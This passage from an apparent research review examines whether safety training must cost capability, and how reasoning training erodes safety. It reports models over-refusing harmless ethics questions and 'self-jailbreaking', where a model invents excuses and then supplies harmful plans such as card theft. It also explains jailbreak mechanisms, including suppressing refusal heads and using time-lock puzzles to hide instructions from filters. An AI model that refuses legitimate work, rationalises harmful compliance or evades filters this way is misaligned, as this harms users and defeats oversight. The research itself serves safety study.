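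According to the paper's abstract, fine-tuning for capability "inevitably compromises safety". This formula cannot support that claim because it sets an upper limit on a loss of capability, which does not show that any loss must occur.

Chen, Shen and colleagues first trained Llama-2-7B on a set of general instructions, which stood in for the safety data, and then on other datasets. The model lost the least capability on code, whose prompts overlap little with general instructions, and more on a second set of general instructions. This fits the formula, but the experiments test overlap more than safety, because the stand-in data covered tasks like summarising and reasoning, not refusing harmful requests.

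Safety training sometimes damages abilities unrelated to refusal. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Lin and colleagues in which training a model on people's preferences between answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback) made it worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. The theorem cannot explain those losses, because no adversary reverses anything in a translation exercise. A more likely cause is the general damage that fine-tuning can do, and *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) attributes a substantial part of the alignment tax to this kind of forgetting.

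### A worked example: harmful or harmless?

Deciding whether to refuse is a classification task, so the theorem might apply to it. The following example is original to this reference, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose half of all requests are harmful and half are harmless. The robust feature $x_1$ is the model's estimate of what the person wants to do. It is right 95% of the time, and rewording the request does not change it. The weak features are cues in the wording, such as slang, technical vocabulary or a stated purpose. Each cue is unreliable alone, but together they show whether almost any ordinary request is harmful. An adversary can reverse them all by rewriting the request. A model that uses these cues to classify 99% of ordinary requests correctly will then classify at most 19% of rewritten requests correctly.

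Now suppose that a model gets better at working out what people intend, so that $p$ rises. Its ceiling at the same standard accuracy rises too, slowly at first and then very fast:

| Accuracy of the reading of intent, $p$ | Ceiling on robust accuracy at 99% standard accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 19% |
| 0.97 | 32% |
| 0.98 | 49% |
| 0.99 | 99% |

The trade-off still exists at $p=0.99$. A developer who wants 99.9% standard accuracy has to use the wording cues again, which lowers the ceiling on accuracy under attack to 9.9%. But a model that relies on intent alone is now right 99% of the time, with or without an attack, up from 95%. If reasoning training makes models better at reading intent, the theorem allows safety and accuracy to rise together. The theorem does not show whether reasoning training has this effect, and practice at competition mathematics is not an obvious way to learn to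 judge what someone intends to do with a list of chemicals.

The theorem's adversary also rewrites harmless requests to make them look harmful, which few real users would bother to do. Suppose instead that only people with harmful requests disguise them, and that they can match harmless wording perfectly. The model can then tell a disguised request from a harmless one only by $x_1$. Let $q$ be the probability that it refuses when the wording looks harmless but $x_1$ points to harm, and $r$ the probability that it refuses when both look harmless. It refuses a share $(1-p)q+pr$ of harmless requests. Of the disguised harmful ones, it refuses

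$$pq+(1-p)r\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\big[(1-p)q+pr\big],$$

by the same step as in the original proof. The bracket is the over-refusal rate. At $p=0.95$, a model that refuses 95% of disguised harmful requests must refuse at least 5% of harmless ones. At $p=0.99$, it can refuse 99% of the disguised requests while refusing only 1% of the harmless ones.

In this setting, then, more robust refusal brings more over-refusal, which is the only way the decision to refuse can lower a mathematics score. If a model solves 90% of a set of problems and then starts refusing 5% of them at random, its score falls to $0.95\times 90\%=85.5\%$. Even this estimate is pessimistic, because few algebra problems resemble a request for help with a crime. Wrongful refusals should fall mostly on questions about chemistry, medicine or computer security.

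Researchers can check any reported safety tax by counting how many of the benchmark's problems the model declined to answer. If it attempted every problem and still scored lower, something other than stricter refusal caused the loss.

### Requests that the text cannot settle

Jailbreaks have no equivalent of the limit on pixel changes that keeps an altered image of a dog looking like a dog. Tsipras and colleagues themselves noted that the right set of allowed changes to an input depends on the field. *Position* (2025), a critique of research on attacks against language models, adds that "harmful" has no formal definition.

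Theorists can avoid the difficulty by assumption. *Mission Impossible* (2024), a statistical account of jailbreaking, splits each prompt into a concept (what the prompt is about) and a query (how the request is phrased), and assumes that the right response depends only on the concept. This is reasonable when someone puts a request for bomb-making instructions inside a role-play, since the instructions would be just as dangerous. It is less reasonable when a change of wording changes who is likely to be asking or what a good answer would contain.

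*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) gives an example of a request that cannot be classified from its words. A user asks to see how people break the encryption systems that banks use, and may want history, academic cryptography or instructions for an attack. Suppose that 100 people send this request and three of them plan a theft. The model receives the same text from all of them, so refusing fails 97 people and answering in full helps three thieves. Better reasoning might estimate the proportion of thieves more accurately, but it cannot identify which users they are, because the text does not contain that information.

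The trade-off is inherent for such requests, which are the counterpart of an attack that turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. They also limit how high $p$ can go, because a model can't infer intent more accurately than the text allows. How much this matters overall depends on how common such requests are, which none of these papers measures.

More information, such as the earlier conversation or a verified employer, can reduce the conflict even if the model reasons no better. So can a response between refusal and full compliance. For example, a model could explain the history and the principles but leave out the operational steps. The reward used by Yuan and colleagues favours this sort of answer.

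Capability does matter here, because it raises the stakes. A strong model's account of bank encryption could help a thief much more than a weak model's. A developer might therefore sensibly train a model to refuse more borderline requests as it improves, even if it is no worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Over-refusal would then rise with ability for a reason unrelated to robust and non-robust features.

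### Do jailbreaks exploit non-robust features at all?

A jailbreak could work as the theorem assumes, by reversing features that make the model more accurate. It could also stop the model from refusing while leaving its recognition of harm mostly intact.

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, looked for the difference inside two chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat. They studied attention heads, which carry information from earlier parts of a text to later ones, and measured how much each head contributed to the "refusal direction". This direction is the average internal activity on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. They took the measurements on harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and disguised versions of the same harmful requests that it answered. Because the models refused nearly all the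 attacks, about 10,000 attempts yielded only 176 usable pairs of refused and answered requests for Llama-3 and 378 for Llama-2.

Successful attacks suppressed about 20 vulnerable heads in each model, mostly in the early layers, and made a similar number more active, mainly in the middle layers. When Yin and colleagues weakened a few of the vulnerable heads directly, the models answered most of the requests they had been refusing. Weakening random heads seldom had this effect. The disguise seems to cause the suppression, because the words of the attack template reduced the vulnerable heads' activity, while the words of the original request affected both groups about equally.

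The signal of harm was weaker for disguised requests. Average activity in the middle layers was 28% lower in Llama-3 and 44% lower in Llama-2 than for undisguised harmful requests. The remaining signal was still useful. Yin and colleagues built a detector that uses the models' internal activity and needs no training of its own, and compared it with the models' actual refusals on ten datasets. The scores below combine missed harmful requests with false alarms, and 1 is perfect.

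| Model | Model's own refusals | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.797 | 0.888 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.664 | 0.752 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.506 | 0.860 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.470 | 0.853 |

If the theorem's trade-off were binding, a gain on disguised requests should have come with a loss on plain ones. For Gemma-2B, the detector raised the score on one set of attacks from 0.270 to 0.976 and on a set of plain harmful requests from 0.978 to 0.991. These models are evidently far from the limit at which the trade-off would bind. They more closely resemble the two-feature example of Ilyas and colleagues, in which a robust solution exists but ordinary training finds a fragile one. That would mean the training recipe causes the weakness.

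This evidence is limited. The detector reads a broad set of components, not just the heads that withstand attack. The attacks in the datasets targeted refusal, and an attacker who knew about the detector might be able to fool it too. A score of 0.888 also means that the surviving signal is imperfect, so the condition that $p$ is below 1 still holds. The main analysis covers two small chat models and no reasoning models. *EvalSafetyGap* cautions more generally that finding localised components for refusal does not show that safety as a whole is an add-on filter.

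However, *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, 2026) cites earlier analyses suggesting that successful attacks move a harmful prompt towards the region of the model's internal activity where harmless prompts lie. An attack that does this reverses the recognition of harm itself, as the theorem requires, though other attacks may well work differently.

The fact that some jailbreaks transfer between models does not settle whether the theory applies. We would expect transfer if the models shared non-robust features, and *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the jailbreaks that transfer mainly push a model's activations away from the refusal direction. But two models that learned to refuse in a similar way would share a weakness even if the fragile part of the mechanism added nothing to their accuracy.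 A better test would be to make refusal depend only on signals that survive attack and see whether the model then misjudges ordinary requests more often.

### Proofs that no defence is complete

Several papers prove limits on safety that apply to any training method. Such a limit would support a prediction about reasoning only if it tightened as models became more capable.

The closest result, from *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), concerns a filter that screens prompts and uses much less computation than the model it protects. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, a form of encryption that anyone can open by doing a set amount of computation, but not with much less. An attacker locks a harmful instruction in a puzzle and hides the puzzle in an innocent-looking prompt. The model can do enough computation to open it, but the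 filter can't. If the usual cryptographic assumptions hold, the filter can't even distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

A model becomes harder to protect with an external filter once it is more powerful than the filter. The model in Ball and colleagues' proof is specially constructed to recover hidden instructions and follow them. They concede that it may be contrived, although ciphers that only capable models can read are a mild version of the same thing. A model that can decode a hidden instruction can also refuse it, and Ball and colleagues conclude that judgement has to be part of the capable system. Their result is a reason not to rely on a less powerful external filter, but it gives no reason to think that a capable model's own judgement gets worse. They also prove that some harmful outputs can escape even a filter with more computing power than the model, but in that proof they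 construct the measure of harm along with the model.

Vassilev makes a broader claim that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, based on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some truths unprovable. The proof concerns the statement that every program able to output a certain forbidden prompt is longer than $n$ bits. This is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, because there are only finitely many programs of $n$ bits or fewer. A program could search through all prompts and all proofs until it finds a prompt for which it can prove the statement, and then output that prompt. It would only need to contain the number $n$ and some fixed instructions, so for large $n$ it would be much shorter than $n$ bits. If it ever finished, a short program would have output a prompt that no short program can output. It therefore never finishes,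 so the checker can never prove the statement for any prompt.

The unprovable truth is about how far the prompt can be compressed, and a guardrail doesn't need that information. It can refuse a request for a bomb without computing the shortest program that prints the request. A guardrail that blocks everything is also immune to jailbreaks, so a theorem that attacks get past every guardrail must require the guardrail to let useful prompts through. Vassilev's theorem doesn't include this requirement, and it has no term for the model's capability.

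Chen, Liu and Cao do include usefulness. They treat a jailbreak as a gradual change in the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model. A "refusal-escape direction" is a small change that moves the model from refusing towards answering, while the model still interprets the request as harmful. They prove that if removing every such direction for a region of harmful prompts and preserving the right behaviour on harmless ones require different internal computations, no setting of the weights can do both.

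The proof depends on a property of analytic functions, which are so smooth that their values in one small region determine their values everywhere in the connected region around it. If the computation has to take an exact form for harmful prompts, it must keep that form for harmless ones too. This rules out only the exact removal of escape directions. For example, the function $x^{1000}$ is analytic and smaller than $10^{-45}$ everywhere between 0 and 0.9, yet equals 1 at $x=1$. Similarly, a model could make its escape directions far too weak for an attacker to use and still behave differently on harmless prompts. Chen, Liu and Cao accurately call their trade-off "conditional".

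They tested five models and five kinds of attack, and concluded that these escape directions account for nearly all of the shift from refusing to answering. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the analysis represents the model's interpretation of harm by a single direction, and in a space with so many dimensions, most changes to a prompt will lie almost entirely outside any one direction.

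*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) concerns training instead of attacks. It addresses why fine-tuning on harmless data, such as mathematics tutoring, can weaken a model's refusals. It derives a law under which the damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training would multiply the damage by 16. The law holds when three geometric conditions are all met. The paper calls this fragility "an intrinsic geometric property of gradient descent", the standard training algorithm, and recommends methods that take the curvature of the loss into account. If a better algorithm could avoid the weakness, it is recipe-caused, even if it is intrinsic to gradient descent.

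### Does capability pull against safety?

Yao (2025) makes the boldest claim in *The Alignment Trap*. One of the paper's five "pillars of impossibility" is the law in question, under which the gradient for capability (the change in the weights that improves capability fastest) and the gradient for safety are "generally anti-aligned" in highly capable models, so training for one works against the other.

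Yao supports this theorem with only a two-sentence proof sketch, though the appendix proves several of the others. According to the sketch, capability comes from generalising broad patterns, while safety requires sharp and arbitrary exceptions, and smoothing over the data to improve capability erodes those exceptions. This is a doubtful description of capability, because mathematics and programming are also full of sharp exceptions. Dividing by zero invalidates a proof, and one wrong character can break a program, so a model that smoothed over such things would score badly on reasoning benchmarks.

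The theory's other arguments also have problems. Yao argues that safe models have "measure zero", which means that a model picked at random would have no chance of being safe. But Yao also sampled 50,000 simple random policies and found that 186 of them (0.372%) met the paper's safety threshold. Another argument assumes that only one of the possible yes-or-no functions on a set of inputs is safe, which makes safe functions extremely rare. By the same count, only one function answers every question on a mathematics test correctly, yet training finds good approximations to it. Yao also proves that checking a model's safety on every possible input can take an impractically long time. This is a reason to distrust safety guarantees, but being unable to prove that a model is safe does not make it more dangerous.

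Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, makes it possible to ask what would follow even if the gradients were opposed. Young treats a change to a model as an arrow of length at most $B$ in the space of its internal activity. Safety and capability are two directions in that space with an angle $\alpha$ between them, and the arrow changes each by however far it reaches in that direction. For a given change in capability $\Delta_C$, the largest possible gain in safety is

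$$\Delta_S=\Delta_C\cos\alpha+\sin\alpha\sqrt{B^2-\Delta_C^2}.$$

At an angle of 120 degrees, the two directions oppose each other. With $B=1$, the change that most improves safety gains 1 unit of safety and loses half a unit of capability, but a change that leaves capability unchanged still gains 0.87 units of safety. At 60 degrees, the change that most improves safety also adds half a unit of capability. The angle must be 180 degrees for every gain in safety to require an equal loss of capability. An angle above 90 degrees, the usual meaning of "anti-aligned", is therefore much too weak a condition to make a trade-off unavoidable.

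Young's summary measure, the "tax rate" for one capability, doesn't distinguish between safety training that helps the capability and safety training that harms it. The rate is $\cos^2\alpha$, which is 0.25 both at 60 degrees, where safety training helps, and at 120 degrees, where it harms. Young also describes the trade-off at 0 degrees as unavoidable, but there the formula gives $\Delta_S=\Delta_C$, so safety and capability rise together.

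The more useful part of the theory splits the tax rate into two components. One is a fixed overlap between safety and certain capabilities, which remains however large the model is. The other arises because a model packs many features into a limited number of dimensions $d$, so even unrelated features overlap a little. With $m'$ unrelated capabilities, this second component is about $m'/d$. For 100 capabilities, it is 0.1 in a model with 1,000 dimensions and 0.01 in one with 10,000, but it stays the same if the number of capabilities grows in proportion to $d$. The two components correspond to the inherent and resource-limited readings of "trade-off". Young proposes measuring the tax for each capability in models of several sizes to see whether it keeps falling or levels off. The paper contains no such measurements, so the size of the fixed component for reasoning is unknown.

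Some evidence suggests that the angle is well short of 180 degrees. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu and colleagues (2026) restrict safety training to changes that don't affect a model's general abilities. They prove that what remains of each update still improves safety, whereas nothing would remain if capability and safety were exact opposites. They also report strong safety results with no loss of accuracy in mathematics, code or following instructions.

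### Would causal features remove the conflict?

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make nearly the opposite claim to Yao's. They argue that accuracy trades off against goals such as robustness, fairness and privacy because each goal requires a model to ignore a different kind of change. A model can be accurate on ordinary data by using any pattern that predicts the outcome, including patterns that break when circumstances change. A model that relied only on the causes of the outcome would stay accurate after such changes, and the trade-offs would weaken or disappear.

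Binkyte and colleagues' evidence is one simulation, in which a model predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. A method built on knowledge of which variables cause which did best on fairness, privacy and explainability. A second method, with only partial causal knowledge but data from several hospitals, did better at a hospital outside its training data. They chose the example to show their point clearly and call it a proof of concept. They also accept that some tensions may have no resolution.

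In the theorem's artificial task, the proposal changes the goal more than it changes the trade-off. Suppose that $x_1$ causes the label and the weak features only correlate with it. A causal classifier uses only $x_1$, so it still loses almost five percentage points of accuracy on ordinary inputs. Binkyte and colleagues would say that accuracy on ordinary inputs was the wrong thing to maximise, which is reasonable where attackers can rewrite requests at will.

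For refusal, the advice is to judge a request by what the answer would let somebody do, and to ignore politeness, role-play and technical phrasing. That amounts to raising $p$ and should help against most disguises. It does not help with the question about bank encryption, because the student and the thief differ in their purpose, which neither has written down.

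## Do models lose safety when they are trained to reason?

Openly available models have usually become less safe after developers trained them to reason. The loss ranges from nothing to more than 40 percentage points. Most experiments change several things at once, so they can't show that better reasoning caused the loss.

Most of the experiments use plain harmful requests, and the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues does not explain why a model would start answering those. In the theorem, a classifier becomes more accurate on ordinary inputs and less accurate under attack. A reasoning model that followed this pattern would get better at judging plain requests and worse at judging disguised ones. A model that starts answering plain harmful requests has become worse on ordinary inputs.

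### Before and after reasoning training

The simplest test is to compare a reasoning model with the chat model it came from. Huang and colleagues did this with s1.1-32B, which its developers made by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on about 1,000 worked solutions. They then trained s1.1-32B for five passes on 1,000 safety examples, using either the SafeChain dataset or "direct refusal" examples. The SafeChain examples contain long reasoning before the refusal, while the direct refusal examples contain one short, fixed thought.

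| Model | Average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B after direct refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Reasoning training raised accuracy by 22.6 points and the harmful score by 43.7 points. Safety training then lowered accuracy by 7.09 points with SafeChain and by 30.91 points with direct refusals.

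The direct refusals took away more accuracy than the reasoning training had added. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the model now got 48.8% right, compared with 65.2% for the original chat model. The 1,000 copies of the same short thought probably taught it to stop thinking early, which would hurt its mathematics whatever the examples were about. SafeChain lowered the accuracy of another reasoning model, LIMO-32B, without making it safer. Its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, while its harmful score went from 29.5% to 30.5%. The loss looks like general damage from fine-tuning.

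Huang and colleagues also noticed that among their three reasoning models, the more accurate ones had higher harmful scores. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the comparison wrongly assumes that all three started from the chat model. According to DeepSeek's documentation, the company made its distilled 32-billion-parameter model from a version of Qwen that had no chat training, so the model never had some of the safety it seems to have lost. However, *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a distilled model lost safety even when the starting model had received safety training.

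Models that take images as well as text show a similar loss. *SafeMLRM* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared five such reasoning models with the four models they came from. It tested them with harmful requests on ten topics, both as plain text and through images designed to get past safety training. An attack counted as successful if a judge rated the harm of the response 4 or 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. The abstract reports that jailbreak success was 37.44% higher for the reasoning models. In the detailed results, the success rate rises from 28.2% for the original models to 59.5% for the reasoning models, an increase of 31.3 points. The increase is 25.9 points if only the final answers count and not the written reasoning.

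On one of the two benchmarks, R1-Onevision's average harm rating across the ten topics rose from 1.5 to 3.6 for plain requests, but only from 3.6 to 4.2 for the image attacks, where its predecessor had already done badly. This model mainly lost its ability to refuse plain requests. Only Mulberry-Llama showed the pattern in the theorem. Its average rating improved slightly for plain requests, from 2.3 to 2.0, and worsened under attack, from 2.5 to 3.4.

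### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation

The way developers train a model to reason seems to affect which problems appear. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) evaluated 15 open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They grouped the reasoning models by training method and compared them with ordinary chat models. They tested the models with harmful requests, passages likely to provoke toxic text, questions about the news, and short ethics questions about whether an everyday action was wrong.

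| | Chat models | Fine-tuned on reasoning traces | Reinforcement learning | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmless ethics questions | 0.52% | 82.73% | 15.77% | 32.00% |
| Correct answers to those questions | 59.1% | 25.7% | 53.3% | 52.5% |
| Toxicity score under neutral instructions | 17.7% | 41.9% | 31.4% | 20.3% |
| Refusal of questions about news from after the training data ends | 24.5% | 77.4% | 16.7% | 8.2% |

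The fine-tuned models wrote much more toxic text, but they also refused most of the harmless ethics questions. They refused at the wrong times rather than simply refusing less often. Even when the prompt contained three examples of declining to reveal personal data from the conversation, they revealed it in 82.7% of cases, compared with 22.4% for the chat models and 5.1% for the distilled models.

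The fine-tuned models may also have been damaged more broadly. They answered almost no news questions correctly and refused 73.6% of questions about 2023, a year their training data covered. Even the chat models matched the expected answer only about 6% of the time on those questions, so the accuracy figures are not very informative. But a model that no longer follows instructions about how to answer could do badly on all of these tests without any change specific to safety.

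Kini and colleagues suggest that models become less safe because training moves them too far from the chat model. They measured this drift with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is large when the reasoning model gives responses that the chat model would have been very unlikely to produce. For 1.5-billion-parameter models on the ethics questions, the divergence was 19 after reinforcement learning, 27 after distillation and 410 after fine-tuning, and the three models ranked in the same order by refusal rate. But on the toxicity prompts, distillation hardly raised toxicity even though the distilled model's divergence was 357, slightly more than the reinforcement-learning model's. The measure also adds up differences over every word, so longer reasoning increases it even if the difference at each word is small.

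The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method, because the models came from different developers, who used different data and teachers. One of the three reinforcement-learning models, DeepScaleR, started from a distilled DeepSeek model, so its results reflect both distillation and reinforcement learning. The study supports the claim that reasoning models can fail in different ways more strongly than the claim that one training method is safer than another.

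### The same weights, with and without thinking

The best-controlled test so far is in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026), from November 2026. Qwen3 models have a setting that turns written reasoning on or off, so Latif and colleagues could compare the two modes without changing the weights. They sent each prompt once in each mode, and a judge model labelled the reasoning and the final answer separately. These are the unsafe rates for final answers:

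| Qwen3 model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The unsafe rate was higher with thinking at every size. At 8 billion parameters, the difference just missed the usual standard of statistical significance ($p=0.0535$). If thinking had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about once in 19 experiments. When responses also count as unsafe if only their reasoning contains real help, thinking raised the rate by 5.2 to 13.4 points, and the increase was significant at every size. That measure matters for open models, because users can read their reasoning. But it also gives the judge extra text in which to find something harmful when thinking is on.

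Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, ran the same comparison with different harmful requests and another judge, and found larger effects. Thinking raised the rate of harmful answers from 9.8% to 15.7% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 7.6% to 23.1% in the 32-billion-parameter model. The effect was smallest at 8 billion parameters in Latif and colleagues' tests, but it does not seem to disappear in larger models. In another Qwen3 model, with 30 billion parameters but only some used for each word, the rate rose from 7.4% to 14.1%, while accuracy in mathematics barely changed (41.7% and 42.1%).

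Part of the explanation may be that turning thinking on changes what some of the model's attention heads focus on. In the 4-billion-parameter model with thinking off, Yan and colleagues found heads that focus on the empty space where the reasoning would have been. Removing these heads weakened the model's internal refusal signal more than removing random ones did. With thinking on, reasoning fills that space, and the same heads attend to other parts of the text.

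Both modes use the same weights, so any systematic difference must come from the mode, including the reasoning the model writes. But the comparison can't measure what reasoning training did to the weights, because Qwen trained the model for both modes. The mode without thinking therefore doesn't show how the model behaved before it learned to reason. If training had weakened refusal equally in both modes, this test would not detect it.

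### OLMo 3 at each stage of training

Latif and colleagues tested 12 versions of OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published it at several stages of training, to see how training affects safety. The developers made two branches from one pretrained model, an ordinary chat branch called Instruct and a reasoning branch called Think. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, then training on preferences between answers, then reinforcement learning. The table gives unsafe rates on two collections of harmful requests.

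| Version of OLMo 3 | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct after fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think after fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

The final Think model is much safer than the pretrained model but less safe than the final Instruct model, by about 4 points on one benchmark and 6 on the other. The gap between Think and Instruct was already there after fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning. The two branches also used different data and objectives, so reasoning is only one possible cause of the gap.

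Safety also fell in the branch without reasoning training. On AILuminate, the Instruct model's unsafe rate rose from 4.8% after fine-tuning to 9.8% in the final version, an increase almost as large as the final gap between the two branches. Preference training raised the unsafe rate in both branches. Several kinds of later training can apparently weaken refusals that a model learned earlier.

The developers also applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model, without first teaching it to chat or refuse. Rewarding correct mathematics changed its unsafe rate little: the rate fell from 39.0% to 35.1% on SORRY-Bench and rose from 35.4% to 39.2% on AILuminate. Training on code lowered the SORRY-Bench rate to 25.7%, but training on general tasks raised it to 55.7%. In this model family, learning mathematics did not clearly make a model more harmful when it had few refusals to begin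 with.

### Repairing VibeThinker-3B

Latif and colleagues also tried to restore safety in VibeThinker-3B, a small model with strong results in mathematics. Its unsafe rate was 15.4%, compared with 10.5% for Qwen2.5-3B, which they give as its starting point. This time the judge assessed the reasoning and the answer together, and there were eight responses to each of 200 harmful prompts.

The repair used an evolution strategy. In each round, the researchers made 30 copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, and a judge scored the copies for refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. The algorithm then moved the weights towards the better copies, while a second term pulled them back towards their original values. The training prompts included a safety instruction, which the researchers removed for testing.

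This lowered the unsafe rate to 9.9%, slightly below that of Qwen2.5-3B, with only 30 training prompts, half of them harmless. Accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell from 93.0% to 92.5%, a difference of one problem. Without the pull towards the original weights, the unsafe rate fell only to 13.8%, a drop that could be due to chance. Standard reinforcement learning on a larger set of prompts left the unsafe rate at 15.2% and lowered mathematics accuracy to 88.0%.

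The experiment suggests that VibeThinker was far from any limit where making it safer would have to make it reason worse. However, this result comes from one training run, and the same judge model scored both training and testing. The researchers had also used the test prompts in earlier experiments, and they did not test separately for over-refusal.

### Cases where no loss appears

Harmless reasoning data does not always have this effect. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several chat models on 10,000 reasoning traces about mathematics, code and general problems. The share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled rose from 10.0% to 20.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 13.3% to 25.3% for Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers defined the problem as a fall in safety while reasoning holds steady or improves. Two runs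 with Qwen2.5-14B did not meet this criterion, and neither did Gemma 3 4B, Ministral 3 3B, or Qwen2.5-3B with a different mathematics dataset.

A model can also fail to meet this criterion by getting worse at reasoning, so not all of these results mean that the model stayed as safe. Gemma had mixed safety results and scored lower in competition mathematics. Ministral became much worse at reasoning but did not fulfil more harmful requests on the main test.

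Even in the two models that met the criterion, reasoning hardly improved. Qwen2.5-7B's score went from 10.4% to 10.8% on one year's competition problems and from 10.4% to 7.5% on the next year's, differences well within the variation between runs. Yet its harmful answers nearly doubled. If better reasoning itself caused the loss of safety, a model whose reasoning hardly improved should have lost little, so the training data or the fine-tuning procedure is a more likely cause.

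### Self-jailbreaking

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) describes one way a model's written reasoning can lead to a harmful answer. Asked for a plan to steal customers' card details from a shop, a reasoning model first writes that this is a serious crime. It then writes that the user may be a security professional testing the shop's defences, though the request mentioned no such job, and gives the plan. In other cases, the model treats the question as hypothetical or meant for a story.

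Researchers tested nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on 313 plain harmful prompts. Attack success rates were below 5% before the models were trained to reason and 60% to 95% afterward. The judge counted a response as harmful if it scored at least 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, and this low threshold may partly explain the high rates. The models invented excuses for complying in 20% to 60% of the successful cases, so much of the loss of safety must have other causes.

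When asked directly, three of the models still recognised harm, labelling 95% to 99% of the harmful prompts as unsafe. Phrases such as "maybe the user" did not occur in the training data of s1.1, one of the affected models, so it had not copied its excuses from there.

Yong and Bach studied 102 cases in s1.1-7B to test whether the excuses contribute to the model's decision to help or merely accompany it. They measured two patterns in the model's internal activity, one associated with complying and the other with seeing a request as harmful. An excuse raised the compliance measure by 3.1 units and lowered the harm measure by 2.9. When they made the model rewrite the sentence until it contained no excuse, both measures barely changed. Artificially strengthening the harm pattern after an excuse brought refusals back. But at the end of the prompt, before s1.1-7B had written anything, its compliance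 measure was already much higher than the original Qwen model's, so reasoning training had changed its response to harmful requests even without the excuses.

Adding a few safety examples largely solved the problem. Yong and Bach started again from the original Qwen chat model and trained it on the same 1,000 reasoning problems plus 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety. The new model refused more than 95% of harmful requests, with no loss of accuracy in mathematics or science. About 37% of its safe responses still contained an excuse, but the model refused anyway.

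Self-jailbreaking partly resembles reliance on non-robust features, because a few words reverse the model's estimate of harm without changing what the answer would let somebody do. In self-jailbreaking, the model writes those words itself. However, a non-robust feature also has to improve accuracy on ordinary inputs, so a model that ignores it becomes less accurate. The 50 examples did not lower mathematics or science scores, but the relevant loss would be more refusals of harmless requests, which those scores do not measure.

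Yong and Bach distinguish self-jailbreaking from forgetting because the models still recognise that the requests are harmful. However, another kind of forgetting is possible, in which a model still recognises harmful requests but loses its tendency to refuse them. The higher compliance score before any reasoning suggests that this happened alongside self-jailbreaking.

### Neurons shared by safety and mathematics

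Yan and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions, and the rate of harmful answers rose by about five points on average. In a control experiment, the model trained on text containing the same problems but only had to copy earlier text. The rate fell by 0.05 points in the control, whereas it rose by 5.27 points in the reasoning version. The loss of safety therefore comes from learning the solutions, not from seeing mathematical text.

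The way the solutions were written affected safety more than whether models were trained on them at all. Yan and colleagues had a language model rewrite a set of long solutions in two versions. One contained shortcuts, such as confirming a first guess without checking it or following only part of the instructions. The other was about as long but had the shortcuts removed. Averaged over eight models, the rate of harmful answers rose by about 15 points with the shortcuts and 2 points without them. Without shortcuts, the rate fell in five models, and the average rose only because Mixtral's rate rose by 29 points. The rate for the other seven fell by about 2 points on average. This is good evidence that the training recipe causes the loss of safety, because both versions used the same problems and differed only in how they solved them.

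The researchers tried to locate the damage by switching off the neurons whose activity was most closely associated with refusal. Harmful answers rose by 13.3 points, while switching off the same number of random neurons lowered them by 2.2. Accuracy in mathematics fell by 18.2 points, compared with 7.3 for random neurons. Both abilities therefore depend on the refusal-related neurons, and training that changes these neurons for one purpose can easily disturb the other. The paper describes this as competition between safety and reasoning for the same neurons, but if the neurons served safety at the expense of mathematics, switching them off should have improved mathematics.

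Yan and colleagues classify the loss as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones, and their evidence fits that description. They combined the fall in neuron activity on safety prompts and the rise in activity on mathematics into one score. Over eight checkpoints of Qwen3-4B, this score had a correlation of 0.89 with the rate of harmful answers, though the average correlation across four models was 0.65. This mechanism involves no adversary or fragile cue, so it does not resemble reliance on non-robust features.

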